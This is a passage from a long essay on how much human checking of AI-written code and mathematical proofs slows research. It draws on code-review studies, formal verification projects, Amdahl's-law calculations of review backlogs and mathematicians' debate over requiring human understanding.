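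Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write a test for a specific change, so the test may reject another change that solves the problem equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues.

Mathematicians could write similar checklists for proofs. Schwartz took a step in that direction by stating what made a problem about Möbius bands hard before any AI system had tried it. But whoever writes the checklist must already know a good solution, or at least where the difficulty lies. For an open problem, the people best placed to write one may not learn where the difficulty lies until they read the proof they have to judge.

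### Whether better-written code costs accuracy

A coding version of Kirchner and colleagues' experiment would train two copies of the same model, one rewarded only for passing tests and the other also rewarded for meeting the maintainers' checklist. The difference in their test results would be a legibility tax for software.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports figures that are relevant to this question but don't settle it. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training the open model Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning. After this training, the model's score on FrontierCode 1.1, which grades quality as well as correctness, rose from 44.2% to 50.0%. It is unclear how much of that gain reflects better quality, but scores on three other coding benchmarks also rose, from 68.5% to 73.0%, from 88.3% to 92.8% and from 21.5% to 27.3%.

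That is encouraging, but Cognition compared a finished model with its starting point, so we can't tell from the figures how much SWE-2 would have gained if the training had ignored quality. The general improvement could easily mask a loss of a few points from training for quality, though a loss of 20 points seems less likely to have gone unnoticed.

### Code arrives faster than people can accept it

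Writing code faster does not always make the whole job faster. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random subset of the tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use the tools, although they had expected to save time. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how much today's systems help.

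METR writes that the slowdown surprised many experts, partly because the best models of the time could already resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR's later review of patches makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, because a developer who receives code that passes the tests but isn't good enough has to notice this, then repair the code or start again.

AI now writes much more of the code at large companies, but people are still involved in most of it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. It also reports that engineers had to approve the code. The 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by the company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed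 in 2025. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code.

So only about one change in eight at Google DeepMind needed neither. But the 88% doesn't measure how long people spent. An engineer who typed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one who rewrote half the change. The figure also doesn't show why people were needed. They may have been checking the code, or they may have been telling the model what to build, which someone would have to do however readable the code was.

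The search for security bugs gives clearer figures for work waiting on people. The Next Web reports that of the flaws Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found in open-source software, 1,726 had been confirmed as real, but only 97 had been patched. The security company Trail of Bits keeps a running count of potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases. Of 2,036 potential bugs, the projects had merged fixes for 466 and had yet to decide on fixes for another 213. The other 1,357 had only been reported or confirmed.

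These counts were taken while the work was still going on, and some of the reports at Trail of Bits turned out not to need a fix, so the counts can't be used to estimate how long a typical repair takes. But Anthropic, in a report quoted by CyberScoop, describes the bottleneck as "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches".

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic tried to reproduce each bug before reporting it, to reduce the burden on maintainers who were already receiving many low-quality AI-written reports. Some maintainers preferred not to wait, and at their request Anthropic passed on 1,129 reports without further vetting. Mathematicians may well differ in the same way, with some wanting an unread proof immediately, as the volunteers who started on the 17 million lines evidently did, and others preferring to wait until somebody has checked it.

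Delay matters more in software than in mathematics, because an unpatched security hole leaves people exposed every day. A theorem that nobody has read does no such harm, so mathematicians can more easily tolerate a backlog, unless more and more work depends on it.

### Proofs that programs do not crash

Formal verification removes much of the need to read code, but until recently it took too much expert work for most programs. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the standard example, seL4. It is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's hardware, and is unrelated to Lean's kernel. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day of work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

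Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, 900 times as many as the seL4 proof had (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

People had already written most of what the project needed as a specification. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report, explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then had to prove, for each compiled test program *P*, that

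$$\text{for every input } x \text{ of up to 64 MB, } P \text{ runs on } x \text{ without crashing.}$$

The proof covers all of these inputs, while a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. A 64 MB file has about 537 million bits, so the number of possible files has more than 160 million digits. Claude sometimes failed to prove a statement because the statement was false. OpenNET reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them.

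The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the AI system proved, because seL4's proof establishes that the program does what its specification says. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a narrower property, that each program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). A decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy this, unless the test checked the output. The proofs also apply only to the 239 library entry points that the tests use, running on a mathematical model of a computer.

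Claude's proofs are long for what they establish. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs are probably several times as long per line of program as seL4's. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different proof assistants. The length doesn't seem to bother anyone, since no one intends to read the proofs.

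The saving in human work can be large even when the property is more demanding. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how AI systems translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean, with a check that each translation was right. This took about two days of human work, and Theorem estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 years, more than 300 times as long. The estimate is the company's own, but the saving would still be large if it were somewhat off.

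### What a person still has to read

Google DeepMind's work on Signal, a private messaging service, gives the best figures for how much people still have to read when a machine checks the proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of Signal's own code, including that nobody can impersonate a user or use a stolen current key to read old messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which define the properties and describe how the processor behaves.

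At ten seconds a line, reading 26,000 lines would take 72 hours, or nearly two working weeks. Reading all 6.5 million would take about nine years. Some of the 26,000 lines are also reusable, because a description of the processor can help verify any program that runs on it. Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is reusable in the same way.

An AI agent wrote the specifications too, with people guiding it. The provers then worked without people, and Chaudhuri and colleagues accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. Human effort therefore goes into getting the specifications right, which the kernel can't check.

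zkSecurity shows what such reading is like in a small case. The program being verified carries out an addition for Ethereum, a blockchain whose users can store and run programs. The specification says that the machine adds *a* and *b* as 256-bit numbers and removes one item from its stack, the pile of values it is working on. Twenty lines of what the post calls "cryptic code" follow, and their only purpose is to convince Lean's kernel. The author can read Lean proofs to some extent but suspects that the skill is becoming obsolete.

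The specification is short, but a reader still has to know what it means. Adding "as 256-bit numbers" means starting again from zero after the largest one, so adding 1 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1 gives 0. Someone who expected ordinary addition could approve the specification without realizing that a program that meets it will give this result.

Researchers increasingly verify the compiled program, made of machine instructions, instead of the source code that programmers write. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports such a proof for x86, the kind of processor in most servers and many personal computers. Leip explains that this approach greatly reduces what one has to trust. A proof about source code guarantees nothing about the program that runs if the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, has a bug. So the version of a program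 that people find hardest to read is the safest to verify. Mathematics has a similar tension between a formal proof and the prose that explains it, except that no compiler connects the two.

As proofs become easier to produce, the remaining work is mostly deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to formalize a piece of the company's software in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but they deny that such a run can establish whether the code is correct. The model wrote both the specification and the proof, and the specification might be wrong in the same way as the code. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed,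 but they are surely right on this point.

### Bugs that the proofs did not cover

Unlike proofs, programs can also be checked by running them. In 2026 a programmer who writes at kirancodes.me fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a buffer overflow, a bug that makes a program write outside the memory set aside for it. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, and the proofs about zlib had assumed that the runtime worked.

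jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the overall result. In 105 million runs, the verified code itself had no memory errors at all. The two bugs that turned up were both outside what the proofs covered. This is about as good an advertisement for formal verification as one could want, and it also shows why programmers keep testing verified programs.

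In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Alperen Keles writes that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that the phrase doesn't inspire much confidence that a system is correct. Keles is still very optimistic about the method. The complaint is about the label, since a customer can't tell from it which property somebody proved or what the proof assumed. "Checked in Lean" has the same weakness on a mathematics paper, as the 38 mismatched theorems in OpenAI's release showed.

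Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work. A shop that lets customers use the same discount code twice might never crash, so the no-crash theorem would hold and a fuzzer would not detect the bug. Somebody has to think of the rule before anyone can prove that the bug is absent. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. Models may therefore be able to suggest rules that the specification left out, and a person can then decide which to add.

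### What carries over to mathematics

Stan Letovsky, the researcher who recorded programmers thinking aloud in the 1980s, also built a program that tried to make code easier to understand. Letovsky's program looked for familiar patterns, which he calls motifs, and replaced each one with a reference to a library. Given the shop's four lines, it might have recognised the standard way of computing an average and produced

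```
mean = average(prices)
```

A reader who knows what an average is understands this at once. The library still has to contain the four lines, but a reader who knows the library doesn't have to reread them.

Letovsky suggests that proofs, too, are easier to follow when they are short relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems, so that readers need no explanation of terms such as "group". He accepts that other criteria may exist, but notes that elegance and abstraction also often shorten a proof. Cognition's maintainers reached much the same standard from experience when they asked for code that reuses what a project already has.

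However, the library has to be one that readers know. An AI system could move most of a proof into a new library with 10,000 unfamiliar definitions, and the proof itself would look short by a crude count. For a human reader, the proof's length includes every definition they have to learn first, so the same proof can be short for a specialist who already knows the definitions and very long for everyone else.

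Software testing carries over to mathematics only in part. A program that works on a million inputs typical of its use will probably work on the next one. Testing a theorem on a million cases may support the statement, but it doesn't help check the proof.

Definitions can be tested, though, and this may be the most useful habit that mathematicians could borrow. Consider the two lines

```
example : Even (4 : ℤ) := by decide
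example : ¬ Even (3 : ℤ) := by decide
```

where `decide` is a routine that works out the answer to a simple yes-or-no question. They state that 4 is even and that 3 is not. The second line would fail if somebody had defined `Even` too broadly, a mistake that a successful proof of the main theorem can leave hidden. An AI system could write hundreds of such tests for a new library, and a person could read them much faster than the definitions. Like tests of a program, they would catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for.

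Specifications also change more in software than in mathematics. The shop will one day want to leave discounted items out of its averages, and whoever makes that change will have to understand the old code. A maintainer therefore has good reason to reject code that works but is hard to read. Fermat's Last Theorem, in contrast, will mean the same thing in 50 years, and someone who only cites it never has to edit the proof. METR's rejection rates would so overstate how many AI-written proofs are not good enough to cite.

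They may be a fairer guide for Mathlib, which is software as well as mathematics. Its maintainers have to update it when Lean changes, and contributors keep generalizing its definitions. A million-line proof that the kernel accepts can still be useless to them if nobody can adapt it, much like the code that maintainers turned down even though it passed its tests.

Users of seL4 want a system that works, and its 200,000 lines of proof give them a reason to trust it. They don't read the proof for insight into operating systems. A number theorist, however, may care more about how the Riemann hypothesis is proved than about the result itself, since most number theorists already believe it. Experience with verified software therefore supports leaving proofs unread when people only need to rely on the result. It offers much less guidance on how to get proofs that people can learn from, because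 programmers have rarely wanted them.

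## Estimating the cost in research speed

Nobody has measured how much requiring human validation of AI-written proofs slows research. A direct test would run two similar research programmes for a year, require human validation in only one, and compare what they proved. Until then, a rough calculation with assumed inputs can show which assumptions matter most.

### A limit that faster AI doesn't raise

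Assume that a project used to take 100 hours, of which people spent 20 on validation and 80 on everything else. Assume also that AI does everything else ten times faster, while validation takes as long as before. The project now takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, so research goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if validation took a share *s* of the original time and the rest now runs *k* times faster,

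$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. The 20 hours remain however fast the AI becomes, so the speed-up in this example can never exceed a factor of 5.

| Share of the original time that stays human | AI 2 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
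|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 67% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If a machine also did the validation, and sped it up as much as the rest, the speed-up would be *k*. With a 20% share, human validation therefore makes research 2.8 times slower than it could be when *k* is 10, and 21 times slower when *k* is 100. Research is still faster than it was without AI, but this slowdown grows as AI improves.

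AI might speed up validation as well. If it made validation three times faster, the 20 hours would fall to 6.7 and the project would take 6.7 + 8 = 14.7 hours, a speed-up of 6.8. The upper limit on the speed-up would rise to 15. But validation could also take longer than before, because AI-written proofs are often harder to read than human ones. If it took twice as long, the project would take 40 + 8 = 48 hours and the speed-up would fall to 2.1.

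These figures can help weigh the accuracy that a model loses when developers train it to write checkable solutions. If that training cuts its success rate from 80% to 60%, roughly the loss in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, and extra attempts make up for the failures, the AI's part of the project grows from 8 hours to 10.7. The training saves time overall if it shortens validation by more than 2.7 hours, which seems easy to achieve when validation takes 20 or 40 hours. The calculation doesn't apply to problems that the less accurate model can't solve in any number of attempts, and those may be the most important ones.

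Amdahl's law also assumes that every result needs its own fixed amount of validation. Kwa (2026), of METR, used a more flexible formula from economics to estimate how much AI coding tools speed up research at Anthropic. With validation as the slow part, it becomes

$$\text{speed-up} = \left(s + (1-s)\,k^{\sigma-1}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)},$$

where σ measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. Setting σ = 0 gives Amdahl's law. For *s* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, the speed-up rises from 3.6 to 4.9 at σ = 0.5, and approaches 6.3 as σ approaches 1. The upper limit changes much more. At σ = 0.5 it is 25 instead of 5, and at σ = 1 there is none.

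A rule that people must validate every result keeps σ close to 0. σ would be higher if researchers could let AI produce many results and validate only the most valuable. In Kwa's case, Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half of their time and σ were 0, they could at most have doubled their daily output of code. So the strict formula looks too pessimistic for software research. Kwa warns, though, that some of the extra code may be wordy or barely useful, and that others at METR disagree with the analysis. Nobody has estimated σ for mathematics.

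### How much of the work stays human

The 20% share is an assumption, and the best evidence for a realistic value comes from mathematicians' accounts of their own work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive with AI, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. AI is good at some parts of the job and still bad at others. Dynomight also expects the need to understand the mathematics to limit the pace, however good AI becomes.

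By Amdahl's law, the 50% speedup puts an upper bound on *s*. Work that took 100 hours now takes 67, so the part that AI doesn't speed up takes at most 67 hours. If AI does the rest ten times faster, the part it doesn't speed up takes 63 hours. Only some of that time is validation, because it also includes whatever else AI does badly. Two thirds is therefore an upper bound, and it comes from one person who still mostly follows a workflow from before AI. dynomight thinks a different workflow could be much faster with a human still in the loop.

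In *Large Language Models in Math*, the research mathematician Pixton (2026) puts the gain at no more than about 15%, which by the same calculation would leave about 87% of the work at its old speed. He says the main bottleneck is personal understanding, which depends mostly on time spent thinking about the problem. AI helps him with coding and literature searches, but these never took much of his time. Many of his questions are also open-ended, such as finding a good formula for something, and he finds that AI has more trouble with these than with proving or disproving a statement.

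It is easy to leave out of *s* the time people spend on failed proofs, which is part of the work of validating successful ones. In one of Pixton's examples, he asked a model to prove a statement by a particular approach, and it returned a four-step proof. The first step contained a useful observation, but the other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand and repair them, then replaced them with his own argument. If half of the proofs people read are wrong, each accepted proof takes two readings on average, though a reader may give up early on a bad one.

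Neither estimate deserves much weight as a number, because each comes from one person who couldn't compare the year with the same year without AI. METR (2026) warns, in discussing its own survey on AI use, that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In METR's earlier trial, AI tools slowed programmers down, but the programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. Still, both mathematicians name understanding as a limit, though no one required it of them, and that is probably more reliable than either percentage.

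Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report a larger survey of 637 scientists from across the sciences in the US and UK. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work in about 33 hours, or about 1.2 times as fast. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. One would expect this if AI speeds up the early stages of research while people still do the later ones at the old pace.

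The scientists' backlog is weak evidence about proofs, however. A backlog can grow without any loss of speed, as when a scientist has ten new ideas but runs as many experiments as before. Much of the scientists' waiting is also for laboratory work, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less with that work. Mathematics has no laboratory stage. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science can run the whole cycle of searching and checking on a computer. If so, a required human check might be the only slow step left, and the fixed share in Amdahl's law would describe mathematics better than it describes biology.

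Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. This count includes follow-ups asking for clarification or revision and misses anything the scientists checked on paper or in their heads, so it doesn't show that checking took a third of their time.

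Economists have also modelled research output without a human check. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) is based on about 207,000 research sessions. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science in the economists' model. If AI took over every non-physical step, output would rise by a factor of up to 15 or 16. The economists present these as scenarios, not forecasts.

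Reading a proof isn't a physical step, so the higher figure presumably applies only if machines do the validation. If research that took 100 hours then takes 6.25, adding back 20 hours of human validation brings the total to 26.25, and the gain falls from 16 times to 3.8 times. This is only an illustration, because it treats output in Anthropic's model as if it were the inverse of time. But it suggests that a modest amount of required reading could remove most of the gain from full automation.

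### A queue of 372 results

Amdahl's law counts hours of work and ignores waiting. Suppose that mathematicians had decided to validate every one of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, and assume that two experts spend 40 hours each on every result. The total is

$$372 \times 2 \times 40 = 29{,}760 \text{ hours},$$

or about 16.5 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. Each result would need 80 hours of reading, after an average of about three hours of computation to find it.

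The 40 hours could easily be several times too high or too low. First Proof's June referees spent about 12 hours per answer between them, and at that rate the 372 results would take 2.5 person-years. But those were short answers to problems with known solutions. At the other extreme, *Fast math/slow math* (Antieau, 2026) lists reading a single paper over several months among the favourite parts of a mathematician's work. If each reader needed 150 hours, a month of full-time work, the total would be 62 person-years.

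Even 62 person-years is little compared with the refereeing that mathematicians already do. The American Mathematical Society's review database adds more than 100,000 publications a year, so 372 results would add less than half a percent to that total. But only a few people may be qualified to read any given result, and AI systems can produce more results much faster than universities can train more readers.

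If 200 suitable specialists each gave a tenth of their working time, they would supply 36,000 hours a year, enough to check 450 results, and would clear the October release in about ten months. If a release of that size arrived every three months, there would be 1,488 new results a year. After one year, 1,038 results would be waiting, and a new one would wait about 2.3 years. After two years the wait would be 4.6 years, and it would keep growing.

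DeMillo and Lipton go further and argue that flooding the literature guarantees that people will fall behind in separating signal from noise. In this example, experts do fall behind if they insist on reading everything. They could keep up by reading 3.3 times as fast, or by reading only about three in ten results. Clearer proofs help experts read faster, and may also help them choose what to read, because a clear introduction lets them decide sooner whether to continue.

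Formal proofs would change these figures more than faster reading could. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that automatic checking in languages like Lean greatly reduces the effort of validation in theoretical computer science. If every result had a Lean proof, and each of two readers needed only two hours to check the formal statement and its definitions, all 372 results would take 1,488 hours, less than one person-year. At that rate, the same 200 specialists could validate 9,000 results a year.

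### How long validation has taken

The slowest well-known case is the Kepler conjecture. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computer calculations. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all of the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005, seven years after the announcement. Hales had meanwhile started Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, which completed the machine check in 2014, 16 years after the announcement.

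Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which characterizes the three-dimensional sphere, took less time to check. He posted three papers in 2002 and 2003, totaling about 70 pages, and left many details to the reader. Three teams worked through the argument, and by the summer of 2006 all of them had released full accounts, one of which became a book of more than 500 pages. Experts needed three to four years, mostly to explain what Perelman had written.

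These dates are reliable but a poor guide to the typical delay for an AI-written proof. People remember the two cases partly because validation took so long. The dates also measure elapsed time, during which most of the referees had other jobs. AI has already made the Flyspeck figure obsolete, since Anthropic's system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Perelman's case is probably still relevant to how long understanding takes. A Lean proof would have removed doubts about whether he was right, but somebody would still have had to write the 500 pages, though AI might now help.

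The delay was much shorter for a counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model found the counterexample in May 2026 and that five mathematicians published a human-verified version on the same day. They had presumably seen it before the public did, so the true delay was longer than zero, but it was still only days or weeks for a famous problem, compared with years for Perelman.

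El Louadi contrasts this with the ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs that August. The proofs come to 20.6 megabytes of text, 379 times as much as the 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people have to check. If a line averages 40 characters, the statements run to about 1,400 lines, which would take four hours to read at ten seconds a line. But four weeks after publication, mathematicians were still arguing about whether the formal statement of one result meant what OpenAI claimed. The statements also use 218 definitions written specially for them, so readers have to judge each one without a record of earlier use. A short reading time therefore doesn't guarantee a short delay.

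### Where the human check comes

The same amount of validation can delay research by months or hardly at all, depending on when people do it. Suppose an AI system takes one day to find each of ten results, each result depends on the one before, and a team needs 30 days to validate each one. The team could validate a result before anyone uses it in further work, before the AI system's developer publishes it, or after publication, while others are already using it.

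| When people check | AI finds the tenth result | Outsiders can use it | People have validated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further use | Day 280 | Day 310 | Day 310 |
| Before publication | Day 10 | Day 40, or day 301 with one team | Day 40, or day 301 with one team |
| After publication | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 40, or day 301 with one team |

If people have to check each result before further use, the AI system spends almost all of its time waiting. Extra teams don't help, because there is never more than one result to validate. In return, nobody builds on a false result. Assume that each result has a 2% chance of being wrong, close to the share of OpenAI's October manuscripts with an acknowledged problem after four days. The chance of at least one mistake among the ten is then

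$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%.$$

A mistake in the first result might make the next nine worthless, but the AI found those nine in only nine days. Waiting 270 days to avoid an 18% chance of losing ten days or less isn't worthwhile. Waiting is easier to justify when a mistake would also waste people's time. If different teams validate all ten results at once and the first turns out to be false, the teams on the other nine may have wasted 720 hours of reading, at 80 hours per result. Waiting makes still more sense when somebody plans to use a theorem outside mathematics, for example to argue that a code is secure, because the loss from a mistake could be far greater than the time spent on the proof.

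Checking before publication lets the developer's own research continue at full speed. If ten teams can work in parallel, outsiders wait 30 days in total instead of 30 days for every result. With only one team, they wait almost as long as if the AI had stopped after each result. Mistakes stay inside the company, where fewer people can waste time on them. But outsiders may spend the wait trying to prove something the developer already knows, and the developer gets a head start on whatever follows from it. The developer also chooses who sees the proof first. This could work well for a famous problem, where experts are eager to read an early copy, but much less well for the several hundred other results.

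Mathematicians usually post preprints before anyone has checked them, and others use the results at their own risk while referees are still reading. Perelman posted his papers online and never submitted them to a journal, and experts did all of their checking afterwards. Letting people use AI-written results before anyone has validated them would therefore extend an existing custom. But the custom depends on authors who risk their reputations and answer questions, and on there being few enough preprints that somebody reads the important ones.

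If checking is left until after results are posted, it may never happen. In the queue with four releases a year, nobody would ever read about 70% of the results unless they arrived more slowly. DeMillo and Lipton object that posting a result is different from submitting it to the processes by which mathematicians vet and absorb new work. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a website that would connect the two by letting mathematicians examine and correct AI-generated results after they are posted. A site like this makes it easier to see which results people have checked, but it doesn't give mathematicians more time to check them.

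Checking afterwards is much safer when every result in the chain has a formal proof in Lean. Suppose the first result should hold for all whole numbers, but its formal statement covers only the even ones. If a later Lean proof applies it to 7, the kernel rejects the proof, which exposes the mistake. If the later proof uses it only for even numbers, the proof is still valid. A misstated intermediate result therefore can't make the last theorem false, so people have to check only that theorem's statement and definitions, once, at the end. Someone who takes an intermediate result from the accompanying prose and uses it elsewhere loses this protection.

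For a chain of formal proofs, requiring people to confirm that the final theorem is true might add a few hours of reading, or a few weeks if they disagree about a definition. Requiring them to understand each step before the next one begins would add most of the 280 days. This second delay can occur even if no rule requires it, because researchers often choose their next question based on the last answer. If they want to keep doing so, the AI has to wait until they have understood each answer.

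## Proposals and the dispute over requiring human understanding

Whether an AI system should wait for people to understand its proofs depends on what the proofs are for, and mathematicians disagree about that. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

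### Solved problems as a sign of understanding

A solved problem used to be good evidence of new understanding, because somebody had to have a new idea to solve it. Other mathematicians then studied the idea, simplified it and eventually put it in textbooks.

Even a failed attempt at a proof can teach something. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying at about the age of 11 to prove that two cubes never add up to another cube. He looked at the gaps between neighbouring cubes, then at the gaps between those gaps, and so on. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He found that repeating this process with *n*th powers always leads to a row of *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he met them later.

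An AI system can solve a problem without anyone learning anything from the attempt. Tao (2026) argues in *Math 2.0* that counting solved problems measured progress fairly accurately when proofs were scarce, but is misleading now that they are abundant. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) predicts a backlog at every later stage: proofs will wait to be verified, verified proofs to be written up readably, written-up proofs to be refereed, and published proofs to be worked into the rest of the subject.

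Cohn (2026) also makes a practical argument for understanding in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. He writes that people who only want an answer usually ask the wrong question, because they need some understanding to know which answer would help them. He also cites Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers, which he says has had little impact, even if it is valid, because other mathematicians can't fully understand it. But this example confuses understanding with correctness, since people who can't follow a prose proof can't confirm that it is right either. With a Lean proof, they could at least have used the theorem without understanding the proof.

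Gowers agrees that there is a crisis and that people learn a lot from working on problems. His main reason for not signing the declaration is that he thinks mathematicians have always differed about the goal. Some want to solve problems, others want to understand, and each group values the other's goal as a means to its own. He counts himself among the problem solvers, whose temperament seems to be wrong by the declaration's standards. He suspects, though, that most of the signatories worry less about what individuals want than about what mathematicians understand collectively, and a preference for solving problems doesn't address that worry.

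M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, raised a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He completely agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but pointed out that universities judge young researchers by their publication lists. He found it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He was dissatisfied that 25 people with so much influence had not used it to push their profession to change what it rewards.

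He was right that the declaration contained no specific remedies. Six weeks later, 32 mathematicians at a Harvard meeting proposed some. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments recognize turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics as an important contribution. It also recommends that papers using a theorem cite the account that would help readers most, even if it isn't the first proof. Mathematicians who write good explanations could then earn citations that now go to whoever was first. This would cost little money, but it depends on hundreds of hiring committees changing their habits.

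### Scarce attention and unread proofs

DeMillo and Lipton make a more radical argument, which goes back to their 1979 paper with Alan Perlis. They held that a theorem becomes reliable when people read, criticize, generalize and reuse it, and that a proof is essentially a message from one mathematician to others. On this view, a machine check conveys one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". They now add that AI has made arguments almost effortless to produce, while reading them is as slow as ever. They consider a manuscript effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn anything from it.

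That is too strong, because people can use a theorem without reading its proof. Many published theorems begin "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true". One such theorem is that an odd number *n* is prime if it passes a certain calculation for every base up to 2(ln *n*)², which is about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. In November, that guarantee stopped depending on an unproved hypothesis, and a programmer can now rely on it without reading the 17 million lines. The practical gain is modest, since programmers have other good tests for primes. DeMillo and Lipton reply to this kind of argument that nobody goes through the literature deleting "if" clauses, but the programmer gets the guarantee whether or not anybody edits the old paper.

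Their point about attention is harder to answer. Nobody has to read OpenAI's manuscripts, as DeMillo and Lipton themselves say, but ignoring the manuscripts doesn't prevent every harm. Tao (2026) writes that promising problems are now the scarce resource. Even a rumour that somebody is working on one can prompt a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep their best questions secret, which would slow everybody down.

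DeMillo and Lipton also doubt that formalization settles what a theorem means. Leonhard Euler proved in the 1750s that a solid with flat faces has *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and mathematicians argued for about a century before they settled which solids the theorem was about.

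Lean would have helped Euler by making him define his solids before proving anything. If his definition had included the frame, the kernel would have rejected the proof. But Lean would not have helped him choose a definition worth having, and the argument over counterexamples produced important new ideas about shape. El Louadi makes the related point that as machines do more of the checking, more depends on human judgement about whether a formal statement means what people think it means.

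### Building on results that nobody has read

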